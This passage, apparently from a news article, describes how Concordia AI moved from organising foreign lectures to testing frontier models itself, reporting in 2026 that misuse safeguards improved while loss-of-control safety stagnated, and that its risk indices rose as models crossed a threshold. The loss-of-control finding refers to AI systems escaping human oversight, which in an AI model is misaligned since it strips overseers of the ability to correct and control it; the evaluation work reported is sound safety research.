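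Concordia AI has changed its own work accordingly. It once organised lectures by foreigners, but it reported that Chinese researchers presented their own safety evaluations at its forum during a later World AI Conference in Shanghai. It now also tests frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it published its 2026 report on AI safety in China, with an interactive website, and in August it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.
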